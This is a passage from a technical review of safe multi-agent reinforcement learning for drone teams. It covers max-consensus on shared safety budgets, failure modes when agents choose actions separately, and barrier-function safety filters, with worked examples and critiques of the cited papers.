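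If every message arrives, the largest value moves one link per round along the shortest route to each drone, so max-consensus finishes within D rounds, where D is the network's diameter, the number of links in the longest of these shortest routes between any two drones. *Convergence Time Distributions for Max-Consensus over Unreliable Networks* (Stich, Perner and colleagues, 2026) studies how long it takes when each link fails at random with probability p in each round. For a chain, the delays on the links add up. If A, B and C lose 10% of their messages, the largest value gets from one end to the other within two rounds 81% of the time, within three rounds 97.2% of the time and within four rounds 99.6% of the time.

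Stich and colleagues quote D/(1 − p) from earlier work as an upper bound on the expected number of rounds. This is exact for a chain with the largest value at one end, but it can be too low when the network branches. Suppose three drones are each linked only to a fourth one in the middle, half of all messages fail, and one of the outer drones has the largest value. The bound is 2/0.5 = 4 rounds. The value takes an average of two rounds to reach the middle drone and another 2.67 to reach both of the other outer drones, so the expected total is 4.67. Stich and colleagues' own method accounts for branching and calculates the probability of finishing by any given deadline. The result is exact for networks without loops and a cautious estimate for the rest.

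A drone can't tell from its own value whether the process has finished. If messages are reliable and the drones know an upper limit D′ on the diameter, they can stop after D′ rounds. For unreliable links, *Max-Consensus with Deterministic Convergence in Directed Graphs with Unreliable Communication Links* (2024) adds a second phase. The agents run max-consensus for D′ rounds, and any agent whose value rose in those rounds raises a flag. They then use another D′ rounds to check whether any agent raised a flag, and start again if one did. Unless all the agents begin with the same value, at least one raises a flag in the first pass, so the process takes at least 4D′ rounds. For the chain of three drones, that is at least eight rounds instead of two.

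Moving drones also change the network while the value is spreading. *Fast Consensus under Eventually Stabilizing Message Adversaries* (2015) gives an example in which information takes four rounds to reach every agent, although the network's diameter is two in every round, because agents change places between rounds. If the network stays connected, at least one more drone receives the largest value in each round until all have it, so N − 1 rounds are always enough for N drones, which means two rounds for a team of three and 511 for a team of 512.

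### Delay and old values

Max-consensus takes time, and the drones recalculate their budgets every 0.03 seconds. If they exchange one round of messages per control step, a chain of three drones needs 0.06 seconds to agree. Two drones flying towards each other at full speed get 0.12 closer in that time. The drones could instead fit several rounds into each step, but each round would then have to finish within a fraction of 0.03 seconds.

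During the delay, some drones have adopted the largest budget while others still use a smaller one. Each drone always keeps the larger value, so its budget never falls below its own z_i.

Old values cause a different problem because the stored maximum can't fall. Suppose C needed a budget of 0.30 to get past an obstacle and now needs only 0.10. A and B still hold 0.30 and send it back to C. Deplano (2020), in *Dynamic Max-Consensus and Size Estimation of Anonymous Multi-Agent Networks*, notes that the whole network must restart the standard method each time the value changes. The paper proposes two protocols that follow a changing maximum if the network always stays connected. *MAX-consensus in open multi-agent systems with gossip interactions* (2017) considers networks that agents can join or leave, which must eventually discard the values of agents that have left. Otherwise a drone that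 lands after reporting 0.30 would keep setting the rest of the team's budget.

For Def-MARL, an outdated value that is too high mainly wastes time and energy. Lemma 3 implies that the team is still safe if all the drones share that value, at least when the functions are exact.

### Drones out of contact

If the team splits into groups that can't communicate with each other, each group can find only its own maximum. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is enough because only connected drones need to agree. A disconnected drone doesn't appear in the other drones' observations, so in their model it doesn't affect those drones' constraint values.

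The argument holds if the groups stay apart, but V_i^h covers the rest of the flight, and a drone that is out of range now may come into range later. If a group with a budget of 0.10 meets a group with a budget of 0.30, the drones follow different versions of the decision rule until they have exchanged budgets. The group with 0.10 will also have flown less cautiously before the meeting than it would have with a common budget of 0.30. Two fast drones may already be unable to avoid a collision when they first detect each other, as in the head-on example in the section on local observations.

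Splits are probably common in large, sparse teams. Eight drones in an arena 1.5 wide, with a communication radius of 0.5, have fewer than three neighbours each on average. At that density, a large team of randomly placed drones breaks up into many small groups, because a single large network typically forms only when each drone has about 4.5 neighbours on average.

### A faulty drone

One drone can change the whole team's budget by reporting a large value. If it reports the upper limit z_max, every connected drone adopts z_max. This is safe in theory, but the team may stop doing its job. With the four corridor policies, a budget of 0.80 makes the drones stay where they are.

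So and Fan's simulations of a single F16 fighter jet show how severe this can be. The jet had to descend to a low altitude and stay there without hitting the ground or leaving its flight corridor. With a budget chosen to suit each state, it stayed safe in 82.3% of runs and settled at the target altitude in 84.3%. With a fixed budget of 1.8, it stayed safe slightly more often, in 85.6% of runs, but settled at the target altitude in only 2.2%.

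A value outside the training range could be worse, since neither the decision rule nor the forecasts have been tested there. Drones can guard against this by ignoring any budget above z_max. *Resilient Distributed Averaging* (2021) similarly restricts starting values to an agreed safe interval. It also describes a secure way to spread information when some agents may send false messages, and notes that agents can use it to compute functions other than an average.

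Secure relaying doesn't prevent a drone from misreporting its own budget. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) explains that only the agent knows its starting value, so it can report a false one, follow the rest of the protocol correctly and never be detected. The other drones can't distinguish a faulty drone that reports z_max from a drone in a difficult situation. They could ignore the largest report, as some averaging methods ignore extreme values, but that report is the one that matters if it is genuine.

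A report that is too low is more dangerous, because if the drone that needs the largest budget reports a small one, the team flies with too little caution. The team has some protection against collisions between drones, since the other drone in the pair has the same violation and may report a suitable budget. But when a drone risks hitting a wall, no other drone's constraint function covers that danger.

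### Checking safety needs less agreement

The drones need to agree on a number to choose a budget, but not to check whether a given budget is safe. Each drone can check the sign of its own V_i^h(o_i, z), and a single positive value shows that the team is unsafe. The drone that finds it can raise an alarm without knowing the other drones' values. By contrast, a drone that needs a budget of 0.12 can't tell whether that is the largest in the team until it has information from all the others.

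This suggests another way to avoid the gap in Theorem 1. The drones could run a bisection on the budget together, starting from the middle of its range. Any drone that forecasts a violation at the proposed budget raises an alarm, which spreads through the network. The team then tries a larger budget after an alarm and a smaller one otherwise. Because the joint violation never increases as the budget grows, this search ends at z*. In the counterexample, drone 1 would raise an alarm at every budget from −1 up to 5, so the team could not settle on −1.

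The drawback is the number of messages. Narrowing a range of 3.5 to 0.01 takes nine halvings, and each one may need as many rounds as the diameter of the network. Drones must also distinguish the absence of an alarm from a lost message.

### Flying without agreement

In most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the drones don't exchange budgets. Each drone uses its own z_i, so the drones may fly with different budgets. But V_i^h was trained only on flights in which all the drones had the same budget, so V_i^h(o_i, z) predicts drone i's worst violation if its teammates also use z.

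Suppose the trained policy sends drone A through the corridor first at a budget of 0.10 and drone B first at 0.30. Both orders are safe. But if A uses 0.10 and B uses 0.30, both enter at once, and if A uses 0.30 and B uses 0.10, both wait. Each drone's forecast assumes that the other uses the same budget, so it doesn't cover either case, even if a larger budget generally makes B more cautious.

To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues ran six simulated tasks with three drones each, once with separate budgets and once with the shared maximum:

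| Task | Safety rate, separate | Safety rate, shared | Cost, separate | Cost, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARGET | 97.9% | 96.9% | 0.196 | 0.214 |
| SPREAD | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.162 | 0.171 |
| FORMATION | 98.3% | 98.3% | 0.123 | 0.126 |
| LINE | 98.6% | 98.3% | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| CORRIDOR | 97.9% | 98.6% | 0.247 | 0.255 |
| CONNECTSPREAD | 97.9% | 99.0% | 0.324 | 0.339 |

Sharing made no clear difference to safety. It helped in two tasks, hurt in three and changed nothing in one. If each rate comes from 288 drone flights, as in the paper's usual tests, there were 30 unsafe flights out of 1,728 both with and without sharing.

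The cost was 2% to 9% higher with sharing in all six comparisons, although each difference is small compared with the variation between flights. An increase is expected because the shared maximum is at least as large as each drone's own budget, and larger budgets lead to more cautious flying.

Separate budgets may work well here because drones that are close enough to collide have similar forecasts and therefore choose similar budgets. The decision rules also use the neighbours' actual positions, so a drone can respond if a teammate doesn't act as forecast. The paper doesn't test either explanation directly. The results also can't confirm Theorem 1, since an incorrect maximum and an imperfect forecast would both lead to a few unsafe flights.

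Sharing seems to matter more in large teams. Zhang and colleagues also ran their generalisation test on TARGET with shared budgets:

| Drones | Safety rate, separate | Safety rate, shared |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 128 | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 512 | 99.5% | 99.9% |

With 512 drones, sharing reduced the average number of unsafe drones per run from about 2.6 to 0.5. The paper lists the costs in this test as negative numbers, although the cost function for TARGET can't be negative. If only the sign is wrong, sharing raised the cost by 7% with 32 drones, 20% with 128 and 48% with 512. The largest budget tends to rise with the number of drones sharing, so one drone in difficulty can slow down hundreds far from it. A cost increase that grows with team size would also suggest that the simulated drones shared budgets across much of the team, since small separate groups would have had similar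 maximum budgets at every team size.

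## Why per-agent safety values do not settle the joint action

The max-decomposition evaluates an existing joint policy. Using it to produce one, by having each drone act to achieve its lowest possible V_i^h, can fail even if every drone's value is exact. Sometimes each drone can be safe, but not all of them at once. In other cases the whole team can be safe, but only if the drones' separate choices happen to be compatible.

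### Each robot can be safe, but not both

Suppose two robots must pass through a one-lane gap to reach their chargers. Each has just enough battery to get there if it enters first. A robot that has to wait runs out of power, which violates its constraint. In some convenient unit, the largest future violations are:

| Joint policy | V_A^h | V_B^h | V^h |
|---|---|---|---|
| A enters first | −1 | +1 | +1 |
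| B enters first | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Both enter at once | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Both wait | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Lowest in the column | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Each robot's best value is −1, so for each robot there is a joint policy that keeps it safe. But these are different policies, and no joint policy keeps both robots safe, so the best value for the team is +1.

The error always goes in this direction:

max_i min_π V_i^h(x; π) ≤ min_π max_i V_i^h(x; π).

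To prove this, take any agent i and any joint policy π′. Then

min_π V_i^h(x; π) ≤ V_i^h(x; π′) ≤ max_j V_j^h(x; π′).

The first step holds because π′ is one of the policies in the minimum, and the second because i is one of the agents in the maximum. The left-hand side doesn't depend on π′, so the inequality holds for the π′ that minimises the right-hand side. It also holds for every agent, including the one with the largest left-hand side, which gives the result.

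If any drone's best value is positive, no joint policy is safe, because that drone can't stay safe even with the whole team's help. But the team may still be unable to stay safe when every drone's best value is zero or below.

The two sides are equal if each V_i^h depends only on agent i's own decision rule. Every agent can then adopt its best rule without affecting the others, so all the minima can be reached at once. For example, this holds for drones that fly in separate rooms and only have to avoid the walls.

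### Leaking corners

Researchers in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability met the same inequality when they split a system into smaller parts and computed a safe set for each, to avoid computing on a grid over the full state. In *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* (2016), Chen, Herbert and Tomlin work with "self-contained subsystems", whose motion depends only on their own states and controls. Two subsystems may share some states and controls. For example, a car's east–west and north–south positions both depend on its heading, and therefore on the same steering wheel.

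Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, work out when results computed separately for each subsystem combine exactly. Suppose a car must be outside a square obstacle at a given moment. It hits the square only if both its coordinates are inside the square's range, so keeping one coordinate out of range is enough. The controller can then choose the steering for one subsystem and ignore the other. The split computation gave the same unsafe set as the full one, in about 30 seconds instead of 80 minutes.

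Calculating safety separately for each subsystem fails when a violation in either one counts as a failure and the two share a control. *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* (He, Mariappan and colleagues, 2025) includes such a case. A quadrotor moving in a vertical plane must stay to the right of one line and above another, like a drone near a wall and a floor. Tilting away from the wall reduces the upward thrust, but staying upright does not stop a drift into the wall. In some states the drone can avoid the wall or the floor, but not both. Separate calculations would classify these states as safe, because each assumes that the drone can use its thrust and tilt solely to avoid one danger.

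States where the combined value differs from the true one are called leaking corners. A simpler example from He and colleagues' paper, with numbers added here, shows where they occur. A robot with a top speed of 1 has to get inside the square where both coordinates are between −1 and 1. If it starts at (2, 2), each coordinate has to change by 1. Separate calculations allow each coordinate the full speed, so they predict arrival after one second. But the robot has to move diagonally, so after one second each coordinate has changed by only 0.71 and is still 0.29 short. If the robot starts at (2, 0), only one coordinate has to change, and the prediction is correct.

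*Removing Leaking Corners to Reduce Dimensionality in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Lee, Chen and Tomlin, 2019) presents a method for finding these states and correcting their values. It searches where the subsystems' values are close, because when one value is much worse than the rest, the system can use the best control for that subsystem and the others have enough margin to tolerate it. The method recomputes the suspect states with the full system, then checks their neighbours until the values stop changing. In the square example, 1,344 of 10,201 grid points were wrong after 0.2 seconds of simulated time, and the method corrected all of them in about half the time of a full computation.

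This correction still needs a grid over the full state, which is infeasible for a team of drones. But the method for finding the errors also applies to teams. Conflicts between agents matter most where at least two agents' best values are close to the largest in the team.

Chen, Herbert and colleagues prove that the split into subsystems is exact when the subsystems share no controls, since the best controls for different subsystems then can't conflict. Each drone has its own motors, so this result covers avoiding walls. But a collision constraint depends on the positions of two drones, so its subsystem includes both drones' controls. In a team of three, the pair A and B and the pair B and C share B's controls, so the result doesn't apply.

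Suppose B hovers in a tube too narrow for drones to pass each other. A approaches from the left and C from the right. Both are braking as hard as they can, and each will stop with its centre 0.05 from where B is now. B can avoid A by moving 0.05 to the right, or avoid C by moving 0.05 to the left, so each pair can avoid a collision when considered alone. But B can't make both moves. The best it can do is stay where it is and overlap each neighbour by 0.05. Jang and Xiao's simulated car failed for the same reason when it used a separate safety value for each obstacle.

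### Choices that don't fit together

The team can fail even when the two sides of the inequality are equal. In the section on local observations, two drones that meet head-on at a speed of 0.9 just avoid a collision if they swerve to opposite sides, but not if they swerve to the same side. The joint violation depends on both choices:

| | B swerves north | B swerves south |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves north** | +0.10 | −0.003 |
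| **A swerves south** | −0.003 | +0.10 |

Both drones have the same constraint, so each drone's best value is also the team's best value, −0.003. Even if each drone knows the whole table, it can't tell which way to go, because either direction is safe if the other drone cooperates. If each tosses its own coin to decide, they collide half the time.

A convention such as "swerve to your own right" solves this case. Drones that share a decision rule may learn such a convention, because they always train with drones that use the same rule. But sharing a rule is a disadvantage at a one-lane gap. If two drones approach the gap from opposite ends in mirror-image positions, and their shared rule uses neither randomness nor memory, they either both enter or both wait. They need something to distinguish them, such as an agreed order of priority.

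### When local choices are enough

Teams that share a reward face the same difficulty. Let Q(x, u) be the total future reward if the team takes the joint action u now and follows its policy afterwards. Value decomposition methods build Q from one function Q_i(o_i, u_i) per agent, each of which depends only on that agent's observation and action. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the best-known versions. VDN adds up the agents' functions:

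Q = Q_1 + Q_2 + … + Q_N.

QMIX combines the per-agent values Q_i with a monotone neural network, meaning that its output never falls when one of the Q_i rises. QTRAN drops this restriction but is harder to train.

These methods aim to satisfy the individual-global-max condition, under which the agents' separate best actions together form a best joint action:

argmax_u Q(x, u) = (argmax_{u_1} Q_1(o_1, u_1), …, argmax_{u_N} Q_N(o_N, u_N)).

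The agents can then act without consulting each other. A sum meets the condition because raising any term raises the total.

The condition has a counterpart for safety. Let Q_i^h(x, u) be the largest violation of agent i's constraint if the team takes the joint action u now and follows its policy afterwards. The max-decomposition gives

Q^h(x, u) = max_i Q_i^h(x, u),

and the team wants this to be as small as possible. A maximum is monotone too. If each Q_i^h depended only on agent i's own action, local minimisation would therefore be enough. Each agent's best action would give a value no higher than any alternative, so the largest of these values would be no higher than for any other joint action. The reverse wouldn't hold, since an agent with plenty of room could choose a worse action without changing the maximum.

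Collision constraints break the assumption because the value of swerving north depends on what the other drone does. No monotone combination of Q_A(u_A) and Q_B(u_B) can reproduce the swerving table. Suppose Q_A is no higher for north than for south. Then, whatever B does, the combined violation must be no higher when A swerves north than when A swerves south. But when B swerves north, the table has +0.10 if A swerves north and −0.003 if A swerves south. If Q_A is higher for north, the same contradiction arises when B swerves south.

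More training doesn't help. If all four action combinations are equally common in the training data, the sum of per-agent values with the smallest squared error predicts about +0.05 for every combination, so the drones learn nothing about which way to go. A general monotone function of the per-agent values can fit the data better, but four different fits are equally good. Two of them lead the drones to swerve to opposite sides, and the other two lead to a collision.

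### Changing one agent at a time

Li and Azizan avoid searching all joint actions by improving one agent's rule at a time. They use a single safety value for the whole team, with the discount described earlier, and assume that every agent sees the joint state. Each round of their basic algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the safety value V^h of the current joint policy.
2. Put the agents in a random order.
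3. In every state, let the first agent choose the action that gives the lowest V^h at the next state while the others keep their old rules. Then let the second agent choose, given the first agent's new action, and continue through the list.

If each of n agents has C possible actions, a search over joint actions has to compare C^n options in each state. This method compares only C × n. For twenty drones with five accelerations each, that is 100 options instead of about 95 trillion.

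The convergence proof relies on the fact that each agent can always keep its old action. No agent's update can therefore raise the value at the next state, so following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards is at least as safe as following the old one throughout. The same argument applies at every later step, which means the new policy's value is no higher than the old one's in any state. The values can't fall below those of the best joint policy, so they converge.

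At that point, the agents have reached a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can improve the team's safety by changing only its own rule. Given the other agents' rules, the discount ensures that the recursion has only one solution, so an agent that can't improve any single step can't improve its whole rule either.

In the swerving example, suppose both drones start with north. A updates first and switches to south. B then keeps north, because north is the better response to south, and the drones pass each other safely. If they had updated at the same time, both would have switched to south, then both back to north, and so on.

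However, an equilibrium can be unsafe even when a safe joint policy exists. Suppose two robots carry a long pole towards a pillar, and each can pass it on the left or the right:

| | B goes left | B goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes left** | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| **A goes right** | +0.30 | +0.05 |

If both robots go right, the pole they carry scrapes a wall. If they go different ways, the pole hits the pillar. Going right together is an equilibrium because a robot that switches alone makes the outcome worse. The safe option is for both to go left, but they would have to switch at the same time, and the method never evaluates that joint change.

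The order of updates can decide the outcome. Suppose A starts with left and B with right. If B updates first, it switches to left and the robots are safe. If A updates first, it switches to right and they scrape the wall.

Li and Azizan acknowledge that the method may not find every state that the team could keep safe. They call the set it finds the "maximal identifiable" safe set, although the pole example shows that different runs can find different sets. Outside the set, the agents stop pursuing rewards and reduce the violation as far as they can. If the values are exact, the final policy keeps the team safe when it starts from any state in the set. An equilibrium that misses safe states therefore errs on the side of caution, unlike a leaking corner, where unsafe states are counted as safe.

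#### Adding a task

The full method gives each agent a second rule for earning rewards. Within the safe set, an agent may take any action from which the team could still stay safe by switching to the safety rules. The agents again update one at a time, because actions that are permitted individually may be unsafe together. For example, suppose two slow drones are 0.14 apart and collide if they come within 0.10 of each other. Either could move 0.03 closer if the other stayed put, but if both did, they would be 0.08 apart and collide.

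An agent's current action is always still permitted when its turn comes, so it always has at least one option. Li and Azizan prove that the updates converge to a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can increase the team's reward by switching to another permitted action. The equilibrium is "generalised" because the actions open to each agent depend on what the others do. The result covers reward as well as safety, so the team may also end up with a lower reward than it could safely earn.

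These proofs require exact values and checking every action in every state. The practical version, MADAC, uses neural networks and continuous actions, so it replaces the exact set of permitted actions with a penalty for each agent, weighted by a multiplier. Like the multiplier in the section on training, this one could only grow if the values were exact, because a state that stays safe forever has a discounted value of exactly zero. The convergence proofs don't cover this version.

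Li and Azizan tested MADAC on three simulated robots, each with its joints divided between agents in two ways:

| Robot | Agents | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2 or 3 | Body tilt and running speed |
| Walker2D | 2 or 3 | Body height and running speed |
| Ant | 2 or 4 | Body height, rotation and contact with walls |

The robots had to run forward as fast as possible within these limits. Over five training runs per task, MADAC earned much more reward than two established safe methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. It violated the limits about as often as MAPPO-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah and less often on the other two robots. Two methods without constraints violated the limits heavily. On Ant, MADAC earned about as much reward as the better of these two, with far fewer violations.

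The results support the method as a way of training several controllers for one body. They provide less evidence about teams of drones, as does Def-MARL's single-robot task. The tests used at most four agents, so they also provide little evidence about how well the method scales. They do not show how often training ends in an equilibrium that a joint change could improve. Measuring that would require comparing the method with a full search on a small problem.

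### Learning pairs and passing messages

Another approach keeps the interactions between agents but limits each one to a pair. CG-CMARL, a method by Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, uses a coordination graph to record which agents' actions affect each other. Their experiments link every pair of agents, so ten agents form 45 pairs. A single neural network, shared by all the pairs, predicts a pair's future reward and future constraint reward for each combination of the two agents' actions. The constraint reward becomes more negative with each collision.

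The agents add the two predictions, with a weight λ on the second:

Q_pair = Q_reward + λ Q_constraint.

Suppose one option has a reward of 10 and a constraint reward of −5, while another has 9 and −1. The first option is better at λ = 0, but at λ = 0.5 the totals are 7.5 and 8.5, so the second is better. A designer can change λ after training to set how cautious the team is. Def-MARL's cost budget z allows a similar adjustment.

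The team then needs the joint action with the highest sum over all pairs. To avoid comparing every joint action, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues use Max-Sum, in which agents exchange messages about their options. A message to agent A from its pair with B lists, for each of A's actions, the highest total that B's best response can achieve, given the messages from B's other pairs. After ten rounds, each agent picks the action with the highest total. For ten agents with 25 actions each, this takes roughly half a million table look-ups.

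For two drones that meet head-on, the pair's table covers all four combinations of actions, so it can represent what no monotone combination of per-agent values could. But north and south have the same best total for each drone, so both may pick north. A tiny difference between the totals of the two safe combinations breaks this tie if both drones use the same table. During training, the method adds random noise to the tables before the agents exchange messages, so they all work with the same altered values.

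Except in the case of such ties, Max-Sum finds the best joint action when the graph has no loops. With three or more agents and a link between every pair, the graph always has loops, and the messages may not converge. The method steadies the messages by blending each new one with the previous one.

CG-CMARL adds up collisions, but agents could use similar messages to minimise the largest violation instead. Each agent would take the maximum of its incoming numbers instead of adding them as in Max-Sum, and the minimum over its partner's actions instead of the maximum. This would also be exact on a graph without loops, if each pair's violation depended only on that pair's actions. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues don't test this version.

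#### What the pairwise method assumes

The theory has three main assumptions:

- Each agent's next state depends only on its own state and action. This rules out robots that push each other or draw on a shared supply.
- Rewards and constraint rewards are sums over the pairs.
- Some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare.

The proof that a pair's value depends only on that pair also assumes that each agent chooses its actions using only its own state. In operation, messages from the rest of the team affect those choices, so a third agent can change a pair's future, as the hidden drone C does in the section on local observations.

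Amaya-Corredor and colleagues include this kind of error in a bound on the difference between the learned function Q̂ and the best joint function Q*:

largest error ≤ β/(1 − γ) + ε_MS/(1 − γ) + O(1/√n).

β is the error from splitting the team into pairs, ε_MS is the error from Max-Sum, and the last term shrinks as the number of training samples n grows. Neural networks add another error term for what they cannot represent. If no agent belongs to more than one pair, β is zero. Otherwise, the functions for two pairs can assume conflicting plans for the agent they share. For example, the function for A and B assumes that B will later do what is best for A and B, while the function for B and C assumes that B will do what is best for B and C. The same problem occurs in the one-lane gap, except that here the functions use sums instead of maxima.

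The bound shows where errors come from but gives little indication of their size. The experiments use γ = 0.99, so 1/(1 − γ) is 100 and a splitting error of 0.01 allows an error of 1 in Q̂. The resulting loss in the policy's performance can be up to 200 times the error in Q̂. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues don't calculate β for their task, but argue that it is small because collision penalties are weak compared with rewards. That argument is weaker when λ is high, which is when safety matters most.

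They also claim that the weight λ converges to a value at which the policy solves the constrained problem. The proof relies on a zero duality gap, which holds for a single agent. But the example in the section on training, with two drones that could hover at most half the time, satisfies all three assumptions and has a duality gap of one half.

#### Results for three to ten agents

The experiments use Simple Spread, in which agents on a flat square must cover as many landmarks as there are agents without colliding. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues measured the share of landmarks covered at the end and the average number of overlapping pairs per step. They compared CG-CMARL with five other methods, including QMIX and MAPPO-Lagrangian. They report that, with a suitable λ, CG-CMARL covered at least as much as every other method at the same level of safety for teams of three, four, six and ten.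 With ten agents, one of these methods, MAPPO, reached similar coverage at some settings, but its results varied much more.

The size of the advantage is less clear. For three agents, the text reports 70% to 82% coverage with 93% to 99% safety, but the coverage axis of the matching plot stops at around 50%. The axes for larger teams stop lower, at around 40% for four agents, 35% for six and 25% for ten. Results for different team sizes aren't directly comparable either, because the agents were smaller in the teams of six and ten, which makes collisions easier to avoid.

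Moderate values of λ worked best. When λ was near zero, several agents headed for the same landmark, which reduced coverage and caused collisions. When λ was 5 or above, agents moved erratically to avoid predicted collisions and sometimes caused new ones. No setting appears to have eliminated collisions for four or more agents, since the plots for these teams don't extend to zero collisions. The method improves the trade-off between coverage and collisions but doesn't satisfy a constraint that applies at every step.

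### Planning for an uncooperative partner

Agents can also avoid the need to coordinate by preparing for the worst that the others might do. Write π_−i for the rules of all agents except i. Then

min_π max_i V_i^h ≤ max_i min_{π_i} max_{π_−i} V_i^h.

On the right-hand side, each agent picks the rule with the best worst case. If all the agents use these rules together, none does worse than its own worst case, so the team's value is at most the largest of these worst-case values. If the right-hand side is zero or below, the agents can choose separately and still be safe. This condition is conservative, since a positive worst case may only mean that an agent needs some cooperation.

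Chen, Kingston and Qureshi (2026), in *NeHMO*, apply this idea to robot arms that share a workspace, training a network to predict how well one arm can avoid another that is trying to hit it. Each arm plans 0.1 seconds ahead, assuming the others make their most dangerous moves. At the end of the plan, it must still be able to avoid each of them for the next 0.3 seconds, with a small margin. If it can't find such a plan in time, it makes the most evasive move available. The arms need to know each other's positions and dynamics, but not their decision rules.

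Chen, Kingston and Qureshi tested the method with up to five arms, and with a partner that ignored the other arm. With two arms, the worst-case argument applies directly, provided the learned value is accurate. With more than two, the network still evaluates one partner at a time, so the separate checks can all pass in a state where a collision is unavoidable, as with B in the tube.

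## Barrier functions as local run-time checks

A barrier function only rules out actions that would use up the safety margin too quickly. Another controller, such as a learned policy, chooses the team's action. Constraint-value functions can serve as barrier functions, so an agent that can't derive a good action from V_i^h may still be able to use it to reject bad ones.

### The barrier condition and the safety filter

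In discrete time, B is a barrier function if two conditions hold. States with B(x) ≤ 0 must be safe, and in each of them the team must have some joint action u with

B(f(x, u)) ≤ (1 − a) B(x),

where a is a constant between 0 and 1. With a = 0.3, B may rise from −0.10 to −0.07 in one step, then to −0.049, and so on. It can approach zero but never cross it, so a team that starts with B ≤ 0 and always takes such an action stays safe. If a were 1.2, the condition would let B go from −0.10 to +0.02 in a single step.

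A safety filter enforces the barrier condition on another controller's actions. It takes the proposed action u_nom and returns the action u that minimises ‖u − u_nom‖² among those that satisfy the condition. If u_nom already satisfies it, the filter returns u_nom unchanged.

Barrier functions are hard to design by hand because a suitable action has to exist in every state with B ≤ 0. The constraint function h_i usually fails this test because a drone can satisfy it and still be moving too fast to stop in time.

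### Every policy supplies a barrier function

Zhang and colleagues prove that the constraint-value function of any fixed, deterministic policy is a barrier function. This is Theorem 2 in their paper on DGPPO, another learning method from the group behind Def-MARL. The proof uses the recursion V^h(x) = max{h(x), V^h(x′)}, where x′ is the state that follows x under the policy π:

1. A maximum is at least as large as each of its terms, so V^h(x′) ≤ V^h(x).
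2. Suppose V^h(x) ≤ 0. Multiplying it by 1 − a moves it towards zero, so V^h(x) ≤ (1 − a) V^h(x).
3. Together, these give V^h(x′) ≤ (1 − a) V^h(x). The action that π takes therefore satisfies the barrier condition.

States with V^h(x) ≤ 0 are also safe, because V^h(x) is never below h(x). An engineer can therefore obtain a barrier function by simulating a policy and recording its worst violations. The policy doesn't have to be good, but a bad one gives a barrier function of little use. If a policy flies every drone into a wall, V^h is positive everywhere, so no state satisfies V^h(x) ≤ 0.

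The same proof works for each V_i^h. If all these functions describe the same joint policy, that policy's joint action satisfies every agent's condition at once.

The barrier condition also permits actions that π would not take. Suppose π is the rule "brake at once" and the earlier drone is 0.6 from a wall, flying at full speed. Under π it would stop with 0.1 to spare, so V_i^h = −0.10. With a = 0.3, the value may rise to −0.07. The condition therefore allows the drone to coast for one step, because it would then be 0.57 from the wall and braking at once would leave exactly 0.07. At the next step it must brake at about 0.30, then 0.50, then 0.65, with the required braking approaching the limit of 1.

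This extra freedom is safe because V^h stays at zero or below after every permitted action, so the team can return to π at any time. A new policy that meets the condition in all these states is also safe in all of them. Computing that policy's constraint-value function exactly gives a barrier function that covers at least the same states.

### The neighbour's share

The condition for agent i concerns its value at the next step, which also depends on what its neighbours do now. Suppose drones A and B meet head-on in a tube too narrow for them to pass each other. Let g be the gap between their discs and c their closing speed. Each can brake at up to 1, so together they need a distance of c²/4 to stop, and

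B_AB = c²/4 − g

is a barrier function for the pair. In continuous time, the barrier condition is dB_AB/dt ≤ −αB_AB, as in *GCBF+*. If u_A and u_B are the drones' accelerations towards each other, this becomes

c + (c/2)(u_A + u_B) ≤ −αB_AB.

Suppose both drones fly at 0.5, the gap is 0.35 and α = 5. Then c = 1 and B_AB = −0.10, and the condition reduces to u_A + u_B ≤ −1. The drones must brake by a total of at least 1, but neither drone can check this from its own action alone.

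Li Wang, Aaron Ames and Magnus Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, split such a condition into two local ones, with each robot's share proportional to its maximum acceleration. The drones here are identical, so each must brake at 0.5 or more, and together they satisfy the original condition. Any other shares that add up to the whole would also work, including assigning the pair to a single agent, as described earlier, as long as each agent can carry out its share.

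In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) let the shares depend on the situation. Both agents solve the same small optimisation problem, minimising the total squared change to their two proposed actions, and each carries out its own part of the solution. If A proposes to coast and B already proposes to brake at 0.4, the solution is that A brakes at 0.3 and B at 0.7. The total squared change is 0.18, compared with 0.26 for equal shares. However, each agent has to know what the other proposes.

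All these splits fail if the neighbour doesn't do its share. The gap that A needs, when it brakes as hard as it can and then backs away, depends on B:

| What B does | Gap needed at these speeds |
|---|---|
| Brakes fully | 0.25 |
| Keeps its speed | 0.50 |
| Accelerates towards A, up to the speed limit of 1 | 1.00 |

With a gap of 0.35, A is safe only if B brakes. If B keeps its speed, they collide even though A does twice its share from the start. A could use a barrier function that assumes worst-case behaviour from B, and Choi and colleagues describe a filter of this kind, but it would require a gap of 1.00, and drones with a sensing radius of 0.5 don't detect each other until the gap is 0.40.

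In *HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025), a learned policy picks a skill, and each agent's filter adjusts the actions that carry it out. The filter contains only that agent's own action, which amounts to assuming that the neighbour keeps its speed, so in the tube both drones would brake at 1, twice as hard as necessary. Under the paper's safety theorem, the agents are safe if the barrier conditions hold, but the theorem doesn't show that an agent can always satisfy them.

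### Neighbours that nobody controls

The method of Peng and colleagues can handle pedestrians and human drivers because each controllable robot checks its own copy of the joint constraint, using estimates of the other agents' states. Each robot updates its estimates from its neighbours' estimates and its own measurements. The communication network must be connected, and at least one controllable robot must be able to measure each uncontrollable agent.

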